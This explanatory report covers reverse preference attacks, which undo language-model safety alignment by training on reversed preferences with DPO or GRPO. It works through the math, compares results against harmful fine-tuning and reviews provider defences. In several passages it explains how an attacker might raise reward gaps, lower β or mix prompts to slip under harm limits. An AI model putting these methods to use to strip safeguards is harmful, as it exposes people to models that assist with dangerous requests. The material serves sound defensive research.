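# Reverse preference attacks: how reversed preference training undoes safety alignment, and how well defences work

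## What is a reverse preference attack, and why does it undo safety training?

A reverse preference attack removes a language model's safeguards by training it further with its safety preferences reversed, so that it is rewarded for answering harmful requests and penalized for refusing them. The attack uses the same algorithms and the same kind of data that developers use for safety training, and little else changes besides the direction of the preference. The name comes from *Defending against Reverse Preference Attacks is Difficult*, a 2024 paper by Rosati and colleagues. The information here about that paper comes from later papers that describe it.

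A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus, much of it from the web, and it learns toxic and dangerous material along with the rest. At this stage it can produce harmful text, and *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) gives bomb-making instructions and scripts for racist speeches as examples. Developers therefore add safety alignment, which is further training that makes the model refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. This makes harmful answers less likely, but it usually doesn't remove the knowledge the model would use to write them.

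### How models learn from preferences

Much of safety alignment uses preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label marking the better response. For a harmful prompt, the responses might be a refusal and a compliant answer, with the refusal labelled as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such comparisons are often easier to collect than expertly written answers.

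Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains on the pairs in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a second network that gives each response a score. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) is the sigmoid, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its own responses get high scores.

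Without a constraint, the second stage would push the model towards odd text that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model that training starts from, called the reference model, and penalise the trained model for moving away from the copy's output probabilities. This is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. A coefficient, β, sets the strength of the penalty.

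Direct preference optimization (DPO) and GRPO also matter for the attack. DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. Any program that grades text can supply the rewards.

### The attack and the people who could carry it out

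Reverse preference attacks were proposed before they had that name. Yi, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Safety Alignment in Open-Access LLMs*, proposed "reverse alignment", and one of its two forms was DPO on pairs whose labels favour the harmful response. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, say that work first appeared on 5 October 2023 and credit it with showing that reversed preference data can subvert alignment. They loosely call the method reinforcement learning, although DPO was designed to work without it.

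An attacker may be a customer of a fine-tuning service, which lets customers adapt a provider's model without giving them its weights. In the arrangement the survey describes, the customer uploads data, and the provider trains the model, hosts it and serves its answers. The customer controls the data but not the training algorithm or its settings, and the provider can filter the data. Newer services offer reinforcement learning on similar terms. *Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) studies one where the customer supplies the prompts and the reward function, while the provider samples the responses and updates the model. The reversed preference is then in the customer's own scoring code, and the provider sees only the scores it returns.

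A customer can erode safety alignment by accident, through a badly designed reward or unchecked data. The survey also suggests that a customer might deliberately corrupt a model to embarrass the provider, since the harmful answers would come from the provider's own servers.

With open weights, meaning parameters that anyone can download and retrain, no provider filters the data, and the attacker chooses every training setting, including β. Yi and colleagues assume that this attacker knows the whole architecture and can train offline for a while. With or without a provider, a serious attacker wants the model to assist with requests it ought to refuse, and to keep the reasoning and coding ability that makes its assistance useful. *Token Buncher* (2025) treats these as separate aims.

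The best-known way to undo safety training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on harmful answers, which is simpler than preference reversal. The attacker trains the model to imitate full harmful responses to harmful prompts. Someone has to write those responses or extract them from an uncensored model, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *HarmRLVR*. Reversed DPO also needs harmful responses, but it pairs each one with a refusal, which the aligned model can supply. Training then makes the harmful response more likely and the refusal less likely. Reversed reinforcement learning needs no written answers, because the model generates its own responses and the most harmful ones receive the highest reward.

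Preference poisoning also involves flipped labels, but the attacker is not the one training the model. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) consider an outsider who infiltrates the annotators through fake accounts or bribes and flips a limited number of labels in a dataset that a developer later uses in good faith. The attacker leaves the responses unchanged and wants the corruption to go unnoticed. In their safety-alignment experiment, flipping 0.3% of the labels promoted the attacker's chosen responses with a success rate of nearly 100%. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes a version that flips labels only on pairs about a selected topic.

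A reverse preference attacker controls the whole safety signal, so there is no majority of true labels. Defences such as the one in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), which drops or down-weights the most influential pairs, assume that only a limited number of labels are false, and that assumption does not hold here.

### Why the reversal works

RLHF looks for the response probabilities that maximise expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take as their starting point:

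π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y a response, r the reward, π_ref the reference model's probability and π the trained model's. Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. So training to the optimum re-weights responses that the reference model could already give. The exponential is never zero, so a finite penalty shrinks a response's probability by some factor but never to zero, and a later reward can multiply it back up. Yi and colleagues likewise say that harmful knowledge remains in the model after alignment and that suitable fine-tuning can reactivate it.

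Numbers make this concrete. Suppose a model can do only two things with a certain harmful request, refuse or comply. Write the formula for each and divide one by the other. Z(x) cancels, and what remains is a rule about odds:

odds of refusal after training = odds before × exp(gap/β)

The gap is the reward for refusing minus the reward for complying. A base model that refuses 20% of the time has refusal odds of 0.25. Safety training with a gap of 6β multiplies those odds by e⁶, about 403, so the model now refuses about 99% of the time. An attacker then uses this aligned model as the new reference model and trains with the same gap reversed. This divides the odds by e⁶ and returns the refusal rate to exactly 20%.

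| Stage | Odds of refusal | Refuses | Complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.25 | 20% | 80% |
| After safety alignment (gap 6β) | 101 | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| After reversal, same gap, same β | 0.25 | 20% | 80% |
| After reversal, same gap, β halved | 0.0006 | 0.06% | 99.94% |
| After reversal, same gap, β doubled | 5.0 | 83% | 17% |

The last two rows show what happens when an attacker uses a different β from the developer's. Halving β pushes the model far past the base model, to compliance of about 99.9%, while doubling it leaves most of the safety training intact. The result depends only on the ratio of the reward gap to β, so in ordinary RLHF a service customer who cannot change β could get the same effect as halving it by using a larger reward gap. This doesn't work with GRPO, which divides rewards by their spread within the group and so cancels any rescaling.

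An ordinary KL penalty gave little protection when Liu and colleagues tested a GRPO attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. They define attack success rate as the share of responses that a judge model gives the highest harmfulness rating. The rate was 1.8% before the attack and 96.9% after an attack without the penalty. With the penalty, it was still 94.1% or 87.2%, depending on where the penalty entered the calculation.

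DPO reaches the reversal by a shorter road. Take the logarithm of the optimum above and solve for the reward: it equals β·log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to one prompt, so that extra term vanishes, and the labels can train the language model directly. For a pair with chosen response c and rejected response d, define a margin

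m = log[π(c|x)/π_ref(c|x)] − log[π(d|x)/π_ref(d|x)]

which measures how far training has moved the model towards c and away from d since it started. The DPO loss, averaged over all pairs, is −log σ(β·m). Minimising it widens the margin.

Swapping the labels exchanges c and d and turns m into −m. The loss becomes −log σ(−β·m), the same expression with a minus sign inside the sigmoid. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, write the label itself as a +1 or −1 in that position, and they work out the gradient (the direction and size of the change in the loss as the weights change) for both cases. With ∇m for the gradient of the margin, the two are:

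- correct label: −β · σ(−β·m) · ∇m
- swapped label: +β · σ(β·m) · ∇m

When training begins, the model is identical to its reference model, so m = 0 and both sigmoids equal one half. The gradient is then −(β/2)·∇m for safety training and +(β/2)·∇m for the attack. An attacker's first step on a pair is therefore the exact opposite of the step that more safety training on that pair would take. This symmetry is exact only at the start. As the attack succeeds, m falls below zero and the attack's steps shrink, and the attack does not retrace the path by which the developer aligned the model.

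GRPO works the same way. It scores each response by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation, so negating the rewards flips the sign of every score. Algorithms like this have no separate safety mechanism that an attacker would need to disable.

There is some evidence that undoing alignment is easier than instilling it, even though the gradients are equal and opposite. For *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji and colleagues saved snapshots of models during supervised fine-tuning. They then compared training an earlier snapshot on data for a later stage with training the later snapshot on data for the earlier stage. Going backwards gave lower training loss across all their models and datasets. Their explanation, as restated in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), is that the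 pre-training corpus is far larger than the alignment data and so influences the model far more. The experiment measured loss in supervised training, not refusal rates under reversed preferences, so it supports the general picture of alignment as a shallow layer more than any particular claim about the attack.

### What the idealisation leaves out

The return to exactly 20% depends on a fixed, finite reward gap and on training that reaches its optimum. Reversed DPO meets neither condition, because if every label in the data favours the harmful response, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and has no finite optimum. The result depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and when the attacker stops training. The model may stop short of the base model's behaviour or go well beyond it.

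When Yi and colleagues ran the attack, it worked in some cases and failed in others. They tested Baichuan2-Chat and Llama2-Chat, open-weight models from Baichuan and Meta, at 7 and 13 billion parameters each. The attack success rates below compare reversed DPO with SFT on harmful answers, using AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The last column gives scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness.

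| Model | Before | Reversed DPO | SFT on harmful answers | MT-Bench, before → after reversed DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-Chat 7B | 3.7% | 80.4% | 71.7% | 5.8 → 4.9 |
| Baichuan2-Chat 13B | 4.0% | 58.9% | 75.8% | 6.7 → 3.0 |
| Llama2-Chat 7B | 0.8% | 0.8% | 97.9% | 6.7 → 6.4 |
| Llama2-Chat 13B | 1.9% | 9.4% | 74.4% | 7.0 → 1.8 |

The survey's summary that reversed preference data subverts alignment holds for only one of the two model families. Reversed DPO had no measurable effect on Llama2-Chat 7B in this test, but training the same model to imitate harmful answers broke its alignment almost completely, so the model was not generally resistant to retraining.

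Yi and colleagues suggest that one possible reason is that Llama2-Chat needed a larger β, which kept it closer to its reference model. This fits the bottom row of the worked example, but they did not isolate the effect of β. They also measured the probability each model assigned to a set of harmful answers before any attack. Baichuan2-Chat 7B assigned them a much higher probability than the other three models did, and the optimum formula suggests this would make reversal easier, because it multiplies by π_ref. But the attack also worked on Baichuan2-Chat 13B, which had not assigned those answers such a high probability.

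Unlike the model in a two-outcome example, a real model can do something other than refuse or comply, as the collapse of Llama2-Chat 13B to 1.8 on MT-Bench suggests. The DPO loss depends only on the margin between two particular responses, and that margin can widen while both become less likely and other text becomes more likely. Yi and colleagues report that reversed DPO often produced invalid responses from deeply aligned models. Baichuan2-Chat 13B answered one harmful request with the single word "pure".

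Reinforcement learning has a different practical limit. The theoretical optimum accounts for every possible response, but GRPO learns only from the responses it samples. The attack therefore works only if the aligned model fails to refuse at least occasionally. If it refuses every time and all the refusals earn the same reward, no response scores above the average and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

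The 20% figure also oversimplifies the comparison with the base model. Before any alignment, Llama2 7B had an attack success rate of 38% on AdvBench, while the aligned version reached 98% after SFT on harmful answers. Yi and colleagues observe that when the base model failed to give a harmful answer, it was often because it had never learned to follow instructions. An attacker who starts from the aligned chat model keeps its ability to follow instructions, so the resulting model can be more useful for harm than the base model.

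Last, the optimum treats each prompt separately, so it does not imply that reversing preferences on some harmful requests will change the model's answers to others. An attack that worked only on its training prompts would be of little use. In experiments, the effect mostly spreads to other prompts. Yi and colleagues split their test prompts into two groups by similarity to the training prompts and compared attack success rates. For reversed DPO, the rates differed by at most 7 percentage points on three of the four models and by 28 points on the fourth.

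In *Bait*, Huang and colleagues used harmful reinforcement learning to retrain GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They then asked it for help with a software attack that they could not find in the training data. The original model had refused such requests, but the retrained one complied. Its written reasoning also changed from refusal to compliance, although the reward function scored only the final answers.

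## How effective is it compared with other harmful fine-tuning?

In a 2024 paper, Rosati and colleagues asked whether attacks that use preferences or rewards do more damage than attacks that imitate harmful answers. Liu and colleagues credit the paper with the first study of harmful reinforcement learning and list it under a later title, *Evaluating Defences against Unsafe Feedback in RLHF*. They say it used DPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model, and found that such training can be more destructive than harmful SFT. *Token Buncher* calls the 2024 experiments preliminary and reports that the attacks readily bypassed existing defences. Neither account gives figures, but later experiments do, and they support the finding much better for reinforcement learning than for DPO.

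### Reinforcement learning compared with SFT

*Token Buncher* compares GRPO and SFT using the same harmful requests and hardware, and similar training time. SFT also received a written harmful answer to each request, while GRPO received only scores from a model that rates harmfulness. The paper tests SFT at three learning rates, which set the size of each change to the weights. It uses three open-weight models: Alibaba's Qwen2.5 at 3 and 7 billion parameters, and Mistral's Ministral at 8 billion.

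The harmful score below is the share of answers that a classifier labels unsafe on HarmBench (400 harmful requests) and StrongREJECT (313). Performance on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, roughly indicates how much reasoning ability the model keeps after the attack.

| Model | Attack | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 7.75% | 5.75% | 89.4% |
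| | Gentlest SFT | 22.75% | 30.03% | 87.6% |
| | Strongest SFT | 44.00% | 68.05% | 49.4% |
| | GRPO | 45.00% | 78.59% | 89.2% |
| Ministral-8B | None | 21.50% | 20.13% | 73.0% |
| | Gentlest SFT | 42.75% | 69.01% | 74.2% |
| | Strongest SFT | 43.75% | 70.93% | 43.2% |
| | GRPO | 56.50% | 83.71% | 75.0% |

On Qwen2.5-7B, SFT strong enough to break the safety alignment also lowers maths accuracy by 40 points, while gentler SFT preserves maths accuracy but leaves most of the alignment in place. GRPO breaks the alignment with almost no loss of maths accuracy. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model shows the same pattern. The trade-off is much smaller on Ministral, where even the gentlest SFT raised the StrongREJECT score to 69% without hurting GSM8K, though GRPO still did better by about 15 points.

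GRPO's lead over SFT varies with the benchmark. On HarmBench, GRPO and the strongest SFT attack are only one point apart on Qwen2.5-7B, or four answers out of 400. The difference was clearer with a second judge, a larger language model that grades how harmful an answer is, which gave GRPO an average of 9.00 and SFT 6.98 on the same benchmark. The two attacks therefore produced unsafe answers about equally often, but GRPO's were probably more useful to an attacker, possibly because the SFT model had lost some of the ability it needed to write good answers.

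The lead also varies with the algorithm. Under PPO, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.84% on StrongREJECT, less than five points above the strongest SFT run, and 42.75% on HarmBench, slightly below the strongest SFT run. On Ministral, however, all four reinforcement learning algorithms tested beat every SFT run on both benchmarks.

Liu and colleagues found a similar lead for GRPO over SFT with different data and a different judge. The attack success rate averaged about 96% for GRPO and 85% for SFT across five models and two benchmarks. To make the comparison fair to SFT, they searched for good SFT settings and stopped each attack at its most harmful point.

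Liu and colleagues' results are less clear about how much SFT damages other abilities. On Llama-3-8B, SFT lowered average accuracy on three ordinary tasks from 78.3% to 66.1%, while GRPO raised it from 78.3% to 80.9%. On Qwen2.5-7B, though, SFT barely changed the average, from 87.9% to 87.7%. GSM8K is one of the three tasks, so a 40-point fall like the one in *Token Buncher* would have shown up in that average. Liu and colleagues used far fewer training examples than *Token Buncher*, which may explain the difference. How much ability the model loses under SFT therefore depends on how the attacker runs it, while GRPO largely preserved ability in both studies.

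### Reversed DPO compared with SFT

Reversed DPO did much worse. On Llama-3-8B, Liu and colleagues measured these attack success rates:

- reversed DPO: 42.41%
- SFT: 84.28%
- GRPO: 96.86%

DPO used the same harmful answers as SFT but did worse than even ReNeLLM, which rewords the harmful request without changing the model's weights and succeeded 70% of the time. The DPO-trained model tended to repeat the harmful request instead of answering it. Liu and colleagues describe how they tuned SFT and GRPO but not DPO, so a more careful attacker might get better results with DPO.

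*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reversed preference training with SFT on four other open-weight models. It tested SFT both on all of a model's weights and with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. It also tested odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which uses preference pairs but combines the preference objective with ordinary SFT on the preferred answer. The figures are the share of answers to 1,900 unsafe questions that at least two of three automated judges classified as unsafe.

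| Model | Before | Reversed DPO | SFT with LoRA | SFT on all weights | Reversed ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 41% | 74% | 74% | 76% |
| Mistral-7B | 53% | 60% | 78% | 79% | 77% |
| GLM-4-9B | 25% | 43% | 75% | 80% | 69% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 23% | 9% | 51% | 80% |
| Average | 29% | 42% | 59% | 71% | 75% |

DPO beat LoRA-based SFT only on Gemma 2, and it never beat full-parameter SFT. Counting Yi and colleagues' earlier tests, researchers have compared reversed DPO with SFT on nine models, and DPO beat the best SFT run on only one, Baichuan2-Chat 7B. The claim that preference attacks are always stronger than SFT is therefore wrong, at least if it includes DPO.

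Reversed preferences can still make a strong attack, since ORPO used the same pairs as DPO and had the highest average. ORPO's advantage comes mostly from Gemma 2, where SFT with LoRA had almost no effect. On the other three models ORPO and SFT were fairly close, and SFT on all weights was ahead on two. Zhang and colleagues used default settings and gave DPO a lower learning rate than SFT, which may have weakened the DPO attack. But ORPO had the same lower rate, so the rate alone can't explain why DPO did so badly.

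### Why DPO falls behind

DPO's loss measures only the margin between the harmful answer and the refusal, which can widen in two ways. If training makes the refusal a thousand times less likely and leaves the harmful answer's probability unchanged, the margin grows by log 1,000, or about 6.9. It grows by the same amount if the harmful answer becomes a thousand times more likely and the refusal's probability stays the same. The loss is identical in both cases, but in the first the model is no more likely to write the harmful answer than it was before training.

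SFT doesn't have this problem. Its loss is −log π(c|x), where c is the harmful answer, so the loss falls only when that answer becomes more likely. ORPO's loss includes this term too, so it directly trains the model towards the harmful answer as well as away from refusal.

Zhang and colleagues looked for this difference inside Gemma 2 with the logit lens, a technique that shows which words a model would be most likely to produce if it stopped at a given layer. They gave each version of the model the same unsafe question. In the original, the most likely words in the later layers included "sorry" and "apologize". After reversed DPO they were hesitant words such as "not" and "sure", and after ORPO they were words from a harmful answer. This fits the explanation, but a single question is only an illustration.

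DPO seems to be weak only when used for the attack. When Zhang and colleagues used the same six methods to restore safety in models they had already corrupted, DPO was generally the most effective. They suggest that the difference comes from the data. An attacker's data pair varied harmful answers with refusals that are all much alike, so a model can satisfy DPO's training objective by avoiding one stock phrase. Ordinary safety data contain a wider range of good and bad answers, so this shortcut is less useful.

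Liu and colleagues offer another explanation based on where the training answers come from. DPO and SFT are usually offline methods, which train on a fixed set of answers that someone else wrote. They argue that GRPO, by training on the model's own answers, can adjust tendencies the model already has, whereas DPO has to bridge a large gap between the harmful answers and the refusals in its pairs.

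The measurements support part of this. On harmful prompts, the KL divergence between the attacked model and the original was 0.18 after SFT and 0.03 after GRPO. On ordinary tasks, it was 0.13 after SFT and 0.02 after GRPO. GRPO thus made the model more harmful while changing its output probabilities less, which would help explain why the model kept its other abilities.

SFT used the same harmful answers as DPO and succeeded twice as often, so offline data can't fully explain DPO's poor results. The missing push towards a harmful answer better explains why DPO does worse than SFT, while training on the model's own answers more plausibly explains why GRPO does better than SFT. Neither study tried DPO on harmful answers sampled from the attacked model, which would test the two explanations separately.

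The KL penalty explains little of the gap between GRPO and DPO. Liu and colleagues left it out of their main GRPO attack. Their run with the penalty was weaker, but its success rate was still more than double DPO's.

### How far the scores can be compared

Comparisons within one study are much more reliable than comparisons between studies, even when the studies use the same benchmark. Liu and colleagues report 97% on HarmBench after GRPO on Llama-3-8B, but the highest GRPO score in *Token Buncher* is 56.5%. The models, training and judges all differ. Liu and colleagues counted only answers that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave the top rating on a five-point scale, while the *Token Buncher* score comes from a classifier that labels each answer safe or unsafe.

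The judges also make mistakes. Liu and colleagues checked 50 answers by hand and found that GPT-4o-mini came within one point of the human rating 96% of the time. Zhang and colleagues checked 200 and found 84% agreement. Errors of that size could explain the four-point gap between ORPO and SFT on all weights, but are unlikely to explain DPO's 29-point deficit.

All of these direct comparisons used small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters in the three recent studies and up to 13 billion in Yi and colleagues' tests. The attacks may rank differently on much larger models.

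### Lost refusals and new capability

A model that stops refusing can score higher on tests of dangerous knowledge without learning anything new. *Token Buncher* reworded questions that test hazardous specialist knowledge to make the malicious purpose explicit. Qwen2.5-7B answered 15% correctly before the attack, 65% after GRPO and at most 52% after SFT. GRPO's training data contained no answers to learn from, and the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, stayed at 57%. Most of the rise probably came from the model using knowledge it already had to answer questions it had previously refused.

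In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI studied lost refusals and added capability separately. They tested the company's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion parameters, before its release in August 2025. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which is effectively a reverse preference attack, though the paper does not use that term. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its performance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The attack can therefore work on a model more than ten times the size of those in the recent comparisons, but the test did not compare it with SFT for removing refusals.

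They then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, using specialist training data, extra tools and OpenAI's own training methods. They assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing. They compared the results with OpenAI's "High" capability threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

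Biology scores rose substantially. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the loss of refusals and to web browsing. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill.

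The distinction is clearer in cybersecurity, where the original model never refused the tests, so removing refusals gained nothing. Further training improved its results on professional-level hacking puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack, every version scored zero without hints.

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach High capability in either field. OpenAI was judging its own product against its own threshold, but it asked outside experts to review the method and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve, because their specialist datasets were small and their tools fairly simple.

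The result also applies only to one model from 2025. Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach the High threshold. Rewarding compliance gives an attacker access to what a model can already do, so the same attack becomes more dangerous as models improve.

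## Can a provider that controls the training prevent it?

A provider can make the attack much harder, because it controls the loss, the safety data and the finished weights. But researchers have tested most of the defences below against SFT on harmful answers, and the few results against harmful reinforcement learning are less encouraging.

Services that customers could misuse in this way already exist. *Token Buncher* names reinforcement fine-tuning services from OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Amazon Bedrock. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (Yoon, Jeung and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of April 2026, OpenAI's documentation listed four models that customers could fine-tune with DPO: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano. Either list may have changed since.

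### Checking the customer's data

A filter that checks each pair can reject a crude reversed dataset. But Yoon and colleagues found that preference data that looks harmless can also weaken a model's refusals, so screening has limits. A reinforcement learning service may have no written answers to screen, but the provider can rate the sampled responses for harm and check whether the customer gives higher rewards to the more harmful ones.

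Another option is a version of DPO that tolerates false labels. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, the defender knows an upper limit K, smaller than the number of pairs, on how many labels were flipped, but doesn't know which ones and has no clean labels. The method calculates how far flipping each pair's label would shift the gradient, then drops the K pairs with the largest shifts. Any flips that remain have limited influence, which bounds how far training can deviate from training on clean data. Yang, Lyu and colleagues, in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, prove robustness for RLHF that collects comparisons during training, again only against an attacker with a limited budget.

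These guarantees don't help when a customer reverses every pair. Setting K to the total number of pairs would leave nothing to train on, and with any smaller K, every remaining label would still be false. A better statistical test on the labels wouldn't help either, because a fully reversed dataset looks just like the honest work of an annotator with the opposite values. The provider needs evidence from outside the dataset, such as its own labels or a harm classifier.

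The same problem can arise when only a small share of the labels are false. Suppose a customer uploads 10,000 pairs and reverses the 100 that are about safety. Setting K to 100 satisfies the assumption, but the method may drop 100 ordinary pairs and keep all the reversed ones. The guarantee limits the average effect on training across the whole dataset, which can be small even if the model refuses much less often.

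### Putting a price on harm

Instead of trying to recognise a bad reward, the provider can add its own penalty for harm. This is the idea behind constrained reinforcement learning, which maximises reward subject to a limit on expected harm. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied it to language models by training a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgements of harmfulness. The language model then learns to maximise

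expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d)

where d is the limit and λ is a multiplier that acts as the price of harm. This compact form comes from *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025). Training alternates between updating the language model and updating λ, which rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

Suppose a hostile customer gives a reward of 1 for complying with a harmful request and 0 for refusing, while the provider's cost model assigns a cost of 1 to complying and 0 to refusing. With the cost weighted by λ, complying is worth 1 − λ and refusing is worth 0, so training favours refusal only when λ exceeds 1.

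A KL penalty makes the change gradual. Training multiplies the odds of refusal by exp((λ − 1)/β), according to the odds rule for RLHF. The table shows the result with β = 0.2 for a model that initially refuses 99% of the time.

| λ | Value of complying | Refusal rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 89% |
| 1 | 0 | 99% |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 99.9% |

A customer who knew that λ was fixed at 1.5 could raise the reward for complying to 10, and λ would then have to exceed 10. An adjustable λ keeps rising while the measured harm is above the limit. The provider could also cap the customer's rewards.

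These methods work only if the customer can't control the harm signal. If the customer could swap the harm labels, so that refusing got a harm score of 1 and complying got 0, a higher λ would push the model towards compliance. The customer shouldn't control the prompts used to measure harm either, because the limit applies to an average. With a limit of 2%, a customer could mix 98 harmless prompts with two harmful ones, and the model could comply with both harmful prompts without exceeding the limit. The provider therefore needs to add its own harmful prompts to the training and measure harm on those.

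The cost model is another weak point. Dai and colleagues' model, trained on data from all their rounds, correctly classified responses as safe or harmful 86% of the time. A hostile reward would favour the harmful answers that such a model misses. Dai and colleagues also wanted to require every response to be harmless, but they limited average harmfulness instead because the stricter rule is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model will meet even the average limit.

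The method worked well for its original purpose. Over three rounds of training, the share of responses that human raters judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. An adjustable λ also balanced helpfulness and safety better than any of seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. But the developer wanted a safe model and the reward came from honest judgements of helpfulness, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method holds up when a customer rewards harm directly. Dai and colleagues warned that someone could use their published data to train a model with reversed objectives.

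### Adding safety to the loss

SFT and DPO have no explicit reward to subtract a cost from, but the provider can still train on its own safety data alongside the customer's data. *Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) alternates between blocks of training on harmful prompts answered with refusals and blocks on the customer's data. It also adds a loss term that penalises the squared distance the weights move within a block, so that neither block undoes too much of the other's training.

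Alternation alone helped only a little. When a tenth of the customer's data was harmful, the harmful score was 51.6% without safety steps, 48.4% when safety steps made up a tenth of the training, and 46.0% when they made up half. Adding the distance penalty lowered the score by up to another 6.5 points.

Lisa also gets weaker as the harmful share grows. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, raised that share from 5% to 25%, and Lisa's harmful score went from 13.1% to 44.5%, compared with 53.8% for undefended training at the higher share. Their own method kept the score at 4.2%. At each step it compares the customer's gradient g with the gradient s of a safety loss. If the two conflict, meaning that g·s is negative, it replaces g with

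g − (g·s / ‖s‖²) · s

which removes the part of g that directly opposes safety. It then adds the safety gradient.

In principle, this suits reversed preferences well. If the provider held the same DPO pair with the correct label, the two gradients would be exact opposites at the start of training, and the subtraction would leave nothing of the attack. But the provider will rarely hold the same pairs, and gradients from different data conflict much less. With entirely harmful SFT data, Yi and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of only −0.16, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. At that angle, the subtraction leaves about 99% of the gradient's length, so the added safety gradient has to provide much of the protection. They report harmful scores only for datasets that are up to 25% harmful, whereas a reverse preference attacker may upload only reversed pairs.

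*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence called SafeHold against a fully harmful upload. SafeHold uses eight harmful prompts and one standard refusal, all chosen by the provider. It adds two loss terms to the training. One keeps the probabilities for the first token (a word or part of a word) of the response close to those of the original model, and the other keeps every token of the refusal likely. The paper compares SafeHold with other defences, including Lisa and the method from *Safety Anchor* (2026), which ties some of the model's internal activity to that of the original. The figures are average attack success rates for five models on three sets of requests for malicious code.

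| Training | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Original models, no fine-tuning | 52.03% |
| Harmful SFT, no defence | 95.08% |
| With *Safety Anchor*'s method | 73.06% |
| With Lisa | 47.37% |
| With SafeHold's first-token term only | 71.91% |
| With SafeHold's full-refusal term only | 43.34% |
| With both SafeHold terms | 23.05% |

The full-refusal term matters because a model can begin to refuse and then comply. One undefended model still produced harmful content for 22 of the 32 requests where its first token was most likely to begin a refusal. With both terms, the models complied with fewer harmful requests than before any fine-tuning and fully refused only 2.73% of harmless ones.

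SafeHold could perform worse when other researchers test it, as happened with the method in *Safety Anchor*. That paper reports harmful scores below 10%, but Tian and colleagues measured 73% on other models and benchmarks. SafeHold is also sensitive to its settings. Halving or doubling the weight of the full-refusal term raised the average attack success rate on every model.

All three sets of experiments used SFT attacks, but there are reasons to expect a refusal loss to help against reversed preferences too. The reversed DPO loss flattens towards zero as the margin widens, while −log π(refusal) keeps growing as refusals become rarer, so the refusal loss should eventually stop the decline in refusals on the provider's prompts. A GRPO attack would get no training signal if the refusal loss kept every sampled response a refusal. But an attack that samples even a few compliant responses could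 still make progress, especially on prompts unlike the provider's.

### Strengthening the KL penalty

The KL penalty is already part of standard RLHF, so a provider could strengthen it. The GRPO attack by Liu and colleagues still succeeded at least 87% of the time with the penalty in place, but Liu and colleagues were measuring how much removing the penalty helped the attack and did not tune it as a defence.

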